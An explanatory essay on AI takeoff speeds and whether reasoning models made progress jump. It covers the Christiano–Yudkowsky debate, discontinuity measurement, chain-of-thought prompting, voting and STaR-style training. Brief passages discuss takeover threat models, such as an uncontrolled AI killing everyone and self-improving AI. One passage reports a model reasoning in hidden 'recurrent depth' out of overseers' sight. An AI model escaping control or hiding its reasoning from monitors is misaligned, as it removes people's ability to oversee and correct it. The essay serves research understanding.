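# From chain-of-thought prompting to reinforcement-trained reasoning models: did AI progress jump?

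## The takeoff dispute and how a jump in progress is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The idea goes back to 2021 and 2022, when researchers found that a model solves more problems if the prompt makes it write out its steps. OpenAI trained o1, which it released in September 2024, to do this, and nearly every leading developer has since done the same with its own models.

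Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about how fast and smooth it will be. Many of their predictions predate reasoning models, so the effect of these models on AI progress offers a chance to check them. Progress may have stayed on its earlier path, jumped once or become faster from then on.

### How developers build and use a language model

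A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It works in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a word. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts these weights so that the model makes fewer errors.

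Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained to be useful. Further training adjusts the model's weights using far less computation. Sometimes the developer supplies examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

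After training, a user gives the model a prompt, the text it responds to. A poorly worded prompt can hide what a model is able to do. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, for instance through a better prompt, without changing its weights. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and got it right, but its response was longer and cost more.

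Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. Most claims about the pace of AI progress rest on plotting benchmark scores against model release dates. For about a decade, scores rose mainly because training runs got larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation when models are used.

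### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories don't specify when a takeoff starts or ends.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more definite test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the current rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be by far the fastest growth in history.

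The argument for a slow takeoff has two steps. First, a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build the worse version first. Second, a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. If both hold, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrives, with annual economic growth perhaps reaching 50 per cent some years before it reaches 100 per cent. Christiano thought the record of past technologies supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

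The word "slow" is also misleading because a takeoff can be very fast and still continuous, a distinction that the LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to make precise. The arithmetic in another discussion on the forum, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how little warning a continuous process may give. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year until it reaches 1 and then 3. Total output over those years is 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. The last step is the first time output doubles within a year. Output almost doubles over the four years before that, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet output grew by only 2 per cent in the first of those four years.

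Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through Christiano's essay section by section on 14 September 2021 and then argued with him directly. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI beyond human control killed everyone. He accepted that weaker systems would come first, but argued that a system with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect.

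This argument relies mostly on two mechanisms. The first is a threshold in general intelligence. Chimpanzees share most of their biology with humans but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities at once. The second mechanism is AI that improves AI, which he compared with a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows explosively, even though the two piles are almost identical.

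On chimpanzees, Christiano replied that evolution never selected them for doing science or building an economy, whereas engineers will select AI for usefulness from the start, so they will find useful abilities early, while those abilities are still weak. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows what kinds of design are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano expected mediocre self-improvement before great self-improvement, with AI progress doubling in a year, then in six months, then in three. By the end of the exchange their disagreement had narrowed, and both accepted that an AI that could improve itself to overwhelming power in two years would come before one that could do so in two hours. Christiano thought the gap would be years, and Yudkowsky thought it might be much shorter.

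They also disagreed about whether economic output was worth watching. Yudkowsky argued that regulation, housing law and slow adoption hold down growth whatever the technology can do, so output would reflect a dangerous AI too late or never. Christiano pointed to industries with lower barriers, such as chips, data centres, factories and robots. World output has not since come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test cannot yet show who was right, and anyone who wants earlier evidence has to look at what AI systems can do.

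In 2021, Go was the closest thing to a test case. AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, which Yudkowsky took as a break in the trend. Christiano estimated the size of the break using the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. Christiano reduced the figure to about ten years because AlphaZero ran on more hardware and because games against itself probably inflated its rating. He agreed that this was a big lead, but argued that it happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that such leaps become rare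 once an industry is spending billions.

Given that explanation, a jump from reasoning models would count fairly heavily against Christiano's view, because they came from the best-funded part of the field. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test on events before the takeoff itself. Asked about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer code, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that jumps should not count as evidence for a view that allows either outcome. Christiano was not certain of his own view either. Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

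### The size of a discontinuity, in years

Christiano's sum for Go follows a method that AI Impacts had already applied to the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

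size in years = (new value − value on the old trend at that date) ÷ old yearly rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800 units, 190 more than the 610 expected from the old trend. At 2 units a year, those 190 units would have taken 95 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier growth was exponential, the same calculation is applied to the logarithm of the value.

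The researchers call a discontinuity "moderate" if it delivers ten years of progress at once and "large" if it delivers a hundred. They call it "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. If progress stalls for a century and then catches up in a single step, they don't count a discontinuity, because the new point only returns to the earlier trend line.

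Across 38 technology trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, ten of which produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. One of the ten was the development of nuclear weapons, which advanced explosive power per unit of weight by about seven thousand years of earlier progress. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so these counts give only a loose upper limit on the base rate for technology in general. Even in this selection, 18 of the 38 trends had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

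The result also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, put it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which reduces the lead to between 11 and 13 years. Choosing a curve is harder for AI, because the available trends often span only a few years.

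AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* plots the Elo rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The points lie close to a straight line, with no discontinuity equal to ten years of progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years. Image labelling had no ten-year discontinuity either, although the 2012 program AlexNet changed the whole field's opinion of neural networks. These are the only two AI trends in the collection, which Grace notes is not many.

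A ten-year threshold is also high for a technology this young. A jump worth two years of progress would hardly be noticeable in the history of bridges, but it would matter a great deal to someone who expects AI takeoff within a decade.

### Three patterns behind the word "jump"

People who say AI progress jumped may mean any of three things, and what they should expect next depends on which one they mean. A level jump is a one-time rise above the earlier trend line, after which progress continues at the old rate. A rate change is a lasting change in the slope. A fixed-model gain is an improvement in a model's results without any change to its weights.

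A jump in level and a change in rate are easy to confuse soon after they happen. Suppose an index of ability stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. After a jump in level, it gains 20 points at once and then continues to rise by 10 points a year. After a change in rate, it gains nothing at first but rises by 15 points a year from then on.

| Years after the change | Old trend | Level jump | Rate change |
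|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| 8 | 180 | 200 | 220 |

After four years, the level jump and the rate change produce the same score, two years ahead of the old trend. After eight years, the level jump is still two years ahead, while the rate change is four years ahead. An observer with only one noisy reading at year four could not tell them apart, and would need either readings from the first four years or several more years of data.

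Past trends show both jumps and changes in the rate of progress, often together. In 1987, the first warm superconductor to far exceed the old temperature record was a discontinuity equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts found that the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The effect of the printing press is clearer in the growth rate, as the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace inferred that a discontinuity makes further fast progress more likely, but warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only at the third data point, so that one surprising result does not change the forecast.

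Part of the four-year step in chess was a fixed-model gain, in which existing programs improved because they had more computation. In 2008 the Swedish association moved some of its programs to a faster computer with more memory, around the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained around 120 points. The Swedish jump exceeded the jump on rival lists that had kept their old machines by roughly the same amount, so AI Impacts concluded that new software and new hardware had each contributed.

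A language model's score can rise in the same way, without retraining, when someone finds a better prompt or lets the model write for longer. The gain appears on a graph of record scores at the date of the discovery, even though the model could have achieved it as soon as it was trained. Older models may benefit from the same method. If so, a fair comparison requires retesting them with it, which raises the earlier part of the line and shrinks the apparent jump.

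Reasoning models have new weights and also write much longer answers, so either could explain a higher score. The first question is how much of their advantage earlier models could have shown with better prompts or more inference compute. The second is whether the rest of the advantage left progress on the trend from before September 2024, raised it above that trend once, or made the trend permanently steeper. Both questions must be answered to determine which of the two views of takeoff had given the outcome the higher probability.

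## 2021 to 2022: prompts that make a model write out its steps

In 2022, researchers found that a change of prompt could more than triple a language model's score in school mathematics. The idea behind the new prompts came from earlier work on training models to write solutions. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) assembled 100,000 algebra questions with answers and written explanations, and trained a model to produce the explanation before the answer. The explanations supplied the intermediate steps, which the model would otherwise have had to infer from the questions and answers. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a small specialised set of examples, using solutions to school mathematics problems that hired workers had written.

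Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called the intermediate steps a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, their training text added the digits column by column: 9 and 7 make 16, so write 6 and carry 1, then 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8. They fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters (weights) on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models could add with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed without one. On nine- and ten-digit sums, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

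Scratchpads didn't always help. When Nye and colleagues had only 374 programming tasks for training, a model that predicted a program's output directly got 10 per cent right, and one that traced the program line by line got 5 per cent. But they also tried scratchpads without training, by putting four worked examples into the prompt of a model with 137 billion parameters. Its score at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent.

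Hobbyists had found something similar a year earlier. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020, when people were trying out GPT-3 directly and through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication when asked for just the answer, but often succeeded when users staged a dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. A LessWrong post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes using two sessions of the game to add up a list, one to return the next item and the other to keep a running total. This took a couple of retries, and large additions still went wrong. These were anecdotes, with no scores on a fixed set of problems.

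### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues reported the scores in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. At the time, people usually prompted a model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new one. Wei, Wang and colleagues kept this format but included the working in each example answer, and called this working a chain of thought.

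In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the problem is to find how many he has now. The usual prompt included only the answer, 11. The new prompt also included the working, that two cans of three make six balls, and five and six make eleven. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the usual prompt, the model answered 27. After the prompt with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 leaves 3 and 3 + 6 makes 9, and answered 9.

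The researchers wrote eight such examples and used the same eight on four mathematics benchmarks, without changing any model's weights. The hardest benchmark was GSM8K, the school word problems that Cobbe's group had published. The researchers tested five model families: UL2, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought |
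|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

With eight examples in a prompt, PaLM passed the best earlier result of 55 per cent. Cobbe's group had reached that figure by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of solutions and training a second model, a verifier, to score its answers.

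Small models gained nothing from being prompted to write out their steps, and many did worse. The score of a GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion parameters, but their table doesn't support such a sharp threshold, since the method tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

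The gain also depended on the task. On problems that take a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1 per cent with either prompt. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent. GPT-3's score on one test of common sense fell from 79.5 to 73.5 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning.

The wording of the examples mattered less than one might expect on GSM8K. Three of the researchers each wrote their own set, and LaMDA scored between 14.3 and 17.6 per cent with them, against 6.5 per cent without. Other tasks were more sensitive to wording. Two of the researchers, despite their best attempts, could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items. The model did the task perfectly with a third researcher's prompt, so the earlier failures did not show that it lacked the ability.

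### What three altered prompts rule out

Three features of a chain of thought could each explain the gain. It states the equation, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and may help the model access relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations on LaMDA and the largest PaLM using ablations, experiments that keep one part of a method and remove the rest. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5 per cent with the usual prompt and 14.3 per cent with the full chain.

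LaMDA scored 5.4 per cent when its examples showed only an equation before the answer, so the equation alone cannot account for the gain on these problems. Equations did help on MAWPS, an easier collection where most problems translate directly into one or two operations. In one GSM8K-style question, Mike plays table tennis for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 per cent more in the second 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA calculated 25 per cent of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points. When it wrote sentences, it calculated that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in all.

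In the second ablation, the model wrote dots instead of its working, one for each character in the equation. It scored 6.4 per cent, so extra tokens alone were not enough.

The last variation put the reasoning after the answer. LaMDA scored 6.1 per cent, which means the model has to write the steps first and then use them to answer. If the worked examples helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, the order should not have mattered much.

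### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022) that the examples were unnecessary too. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they gave the model the question and its own text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from what it wrote next.

The main model tested was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The added sentence raised its score on MultiArith from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent and on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent, without changing its weights. The starting scores were low partly because the prompt contained no examples. Adding eight examples that gave answers but no steps raised the MultiArith score to 33.8 per cent, still about 45 points below the score with the added sentence.

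The instruction training might have taught text-davinci-002 to respond to such a sentence. PaLM had no comparable training, and its GSM8K score also rose by about 30 points, from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent.

Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen wordings on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5 per cent, 21 points less than "Let's think step by step". "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had proposed in 2021 but had not tested on a benchmark, scored 72.2 per cent. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 per cent and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8, about the same as adding nothing. The words helped only if they led the model to write out steps. "Let's think step by step" brought no clear improvement on two sets of common-sense questions, although Wei and colleagues had used worked examples to raise the largest PaLM's score on one of them,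 StrategyQA, from 68.6 to 77.8 per cent. The sentence adds much less to later models, because developers have trained them to write out their steps unasked.

### Voting over many answers

A model chooses each token partly at random unless its user sets it to take the most probable one every time. Ask it the same question repeatedly and it will produce different chains of thought, some with different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this. They sampled 40 chains for each problem, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer:

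chosen answer = the answer *a* for which the number of samples ending in *a* is largest

Voting helps when a model's mistakes lead to many different answers. If a model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, then in 40 samples the right answer appears about 16 times and each wrong one about 4 times, so the vote is nearly always right. If the model solves another problem 30 per cent of the time but makes one particular mistake 50 per cent of the time, the right answer gets about 12 votes and the mistake about 20, so the vote is usually wrong. On an equal mix of these two kinds of problem, a single sample would be right 35 per cent of the time on average, and the vote about half the time.

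Voting over the answers from 40 sampled chains of thought raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent and a Codex model's from 60.1 to 78.0, compared with using a single chain built from the most probable tokens. Larger models generally gained more, as they had from chain of thought, while the smaller UL2 only rose from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues' method needs no verifier or further training, but 40 samples take roughly 40 times the inference compute of one, and the method only works where answers can be matched exactly.

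Combining the methods can also produce larger gains. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM, with the same weights throughout, scored 12.5 per cent on GSM8K when it answered directly, 43.0 per cent with the added sentence, and 70.1 per cent with both the sentence and voting.

### Why the steps help

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, so it does much of its work in parallel. But when each stage of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the stages have to run in successive layers, and the number of layers limits how many can run. A transformer that answers immediately therefore cannot spend more computation on a harder problem, as Nye and colleagues pointed out in 2021. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes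 input to the first layer, and the next pass can build on it.

A person following a long list of instructions to rearrange five cups only has to make a small update at each step if they write down the order after every instruction. If they have to give the final order after one look at the list, they must combine all the instructions at once.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a formal version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Without a chain of thought, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can perform in sequence. With *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* elementary logic gates can. Tracking the five cups takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. The claim that no transformer of fixed depth can track them through arbitrarily long lists without writing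 out steps depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

The chain also has to be long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain that grows only logarithmically with the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal on serial problems. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

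Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on four tasks. One, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, is easy to do in parallel. The others, which include repeated squaring and rearranging objects, probably aren't. On these, networks that answered without writing out steps either needed very many layers or failed, while shallow networks succeeded when they used a chain of thought.

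Standard transformers have this limit, but other designs may not. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped models, which add serial steps by running the same layers repeatedly, without writing the steps down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth" to reason outside the usual written sequence.

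The failure of the dots is consistent with the serial explanation, even though they gave the model more tokens. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed so far, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Dots therefore add parallel computation but no serial steps, and the ablation is evidence against extra parallel work as the cause of the improvement. The test was limited, because there were fewer dots than a full chain has tokens and the models had not been trained to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that some recent large models do answer better after a row of meaningless tokens, although the models of 2022 did not.

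A better objection to the serial explanation is that the theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights as problems grow without limit. The cafeteria problem takes one subtraction and one addition, and a large model has dozens of layers, so running out of layers is unlikely to explain why PaLM got such problems wrong.

For short problems, it seems more likely that the steps turn an unfamiliar question into several familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 7 × 26. Suppose a model has seen only products of single digits, multiplication by ten, and addition. It can't answer 7 × 26 directly, but it can write out steps that each resemble something in its training data: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182.

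A drawback of writing out steps is that a mistake in one carries over into the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error can level off, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to earlier errors. Gwern uses a simpler model in which every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a problem with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time therefore solves a five-step problem 59 per cent of the time, and raising the rate per step to 99 per cent raises that to 95 per cent.

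The same formula may explain why the method appeared to start working only above a certain model size. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time solves 17 per cent of five-step problems, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time solves 77 per cent of them. Gradual improvement on single steps can therefore produce a steep rise in the final score. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody in these experiments measured accuracy per step across all the model sizes.

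Writing out their steps helped models a lot, but they did not do it without being prompted to. Gwern guesses that this is because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from. A base model imitates that text, so it tries to give the answer straight away.

### An ability nobody had measured

All of these results are fixed-model gains, so a curve of performance against training compute would not have predicted them. With a chain of thought, the largest existing PaLM model could already reach 50 per cent on GSM8K, although answer-only scores of 4.9, 9.6 and 17.9 per cent at increasing sizes would have suggested that a much larger model was needed. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9 per cent with a chain of thought, beating the 17.9 per cent that the 540-billion-parameter model, almost nine times larger, scored without one.

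How large the improvement looks depends on which scores one compares. The largest PaLM's score with eight examples rose by 39 points. The GSM8K record rose by only 2 points when PaLM passed the 55 per cent set by Cobbe's group, because that group had already trained a model to write solutions. Voting then raised the record to 78 per cent. A graph of records would therefore show a smaller and later rise than a graph of a general-purpose model's scores when someone simply asked it a question.

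The new prompt also helped larger models more. It lowered the smallest PaLM's score by about a point, but raised the middle one's by 20 points and the largest one's by 39. Retesting small models with it therefore does little to reduce the jump, and makes scores rise more steeply with model size. Gwern calls this "hidden scaling", meaning that models had been improving with size in a way the usual prompt did not reveal. On a graph of successive releases, it could easily be mistaken for faster progress in training. Part of the effect may come from the benchmark, since scores close to zero can hide real differences between small models.

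Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the paper by Wei and colleagues. Throughout that time, a publicly available model was considerably more capable than most people thought. Matuschak takes this as a reason to doubt that developers can reliably evaluate a model before they release it. The argument is sound, but the best-known numbers make the case look stronger than it is. GPT-3's 46.9 per cent on GSM8K comes from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on data up to June 2021, so it doesn't show what the 2020 weights could do. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and found that the added sentence helped its larger versions a great deal.

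Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a model can do. Their own prompt also gave only a lower bound, because taking a majority vote over many sampled answers improved the results within months. To show that later training gave a model a new ability, researchers therefore have to compare the newer model with the older one using a chain of thought and many samples. Even then, the older model might do better with a prompt that nobody has tried.

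## 2022 to mid-2024: written reasoning becomes training data

With prompting alone, the user has to ask for the steps every time. Fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a model write steps unprompted, but Cobbe's group had to hire workers to write those solutions. In March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues published their prompts, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can write most of this training data itself.

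### The STaR loop

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. It then runs a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. If the new chain reaches that answer, keep it but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
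4. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when its score no longer rises.

Without the hints, a question that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, and the loop eventually stalls. With a hint, the model can reason backwards from the correct answer. In one worked example for this step, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The reasoning that follows is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before the till.

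Zelikman and colleagues tried the loop on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices each.

| Method, all with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompt with chains of thought | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
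| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5 per cent, almost level with the 73.0 per cent scored by a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that was fine-tuned on answers alone. GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone reached 60.0 per cent, so about two thirds of STaR's gain over prompting came from practice on this kind of question, and the other 12.5 points came from the written steps. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J started below 1 per cent on two-digit numbers. After 16 rounds of STaR it reached 89.5 per cent overall, against 76.3 per cent for a model trained without steps.

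The loop works only if the model can solve some of the problems at the start. It failed with GPT-2, a smaller and older model, even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, half of all guesses are right, so the filter lets through a lot of bad reasoning. Sampling more varied chains for each question also let in more lucky answers and made the trained models worse.

### A reward of 0 or 1

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of examples, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest reinforcement learning method then changes the weights, after each attempt, in the direction

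reward × ∇ log *p*(chain and answer | question)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the text it has just written, and ∇ log *p* is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. For a wrong answer the whole product is zero, so the attempt has no effect, exactly as if someone had deleted it from the training set. If two of eight attempts are right, the update makes those two chains more likely, and the other six become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

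Unlike this method, STaR mostly uses the model's most probable chain instead of a random sample, and it makes many updates on one batch of chains before collecting new ones. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later treated such filtered fine-tuning as a simplified form of reinforcement learning and tested how the simplifications affected performance. In its tests on a small model, training on right answers sampled once, at the start, initially worked about as well as repeatedly sampling new answers from the improving model, but later fell behind. A method that also made bad answers less likely did better than both.

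Researchers now call a reward verifiable if it comes from an automatic check, such as STaR's comparison of the model's answer with a known one. STaR thus had the main ingredients of the later training method in March 2022, although in a crude form and on a weak model.

### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Checking only the final answer does not distinguish good reasoning from bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much this matters in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which compared feedback on the final answer (outcome feedback) with feedback on each step (process feedback). They ran STaR's loop, without the hints, on a 70-billion-parameter model and compared the result with the same model trained to imitate human-written solutions. They also trained reward models, which score solutions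 as the verifier from Cobbe's group did. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

For each GSM8K problem, the system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. People then checked the steps in a sample of the solutions with the right answer.

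| Training | How the system chose | Wrong answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR's loop | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR's loop | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

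Models that learned from final answers were nearly as accurate as models that imitated people, and they needed at most four tokens of human-supplied text per question instead of hundreds. However, their reasoning steps were worse. When asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days, one model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct answer of 12. The checkers often disagreed with each other, so the figures in the last column are rough.

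The outcome reward model judged steps better than its training would suggest. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but its own training labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

The same experiments show how much training added beyond what better sampling could achieve. With a prompt of five examples and one answer per question, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model got 46 per cent right. Voting over 96 answers raised that to about 58 per cent, while training with STaR's loop raised it to 64 per cent with a single answer. Voting alone could therefore achieve most of the gain from training. But combining the two raised the score to 76.5 per cent, 18 points more than voting alone.

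OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from the base version of GPT-4, the company's leading model that year, and used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Hired workers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mainly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. The workers produced 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

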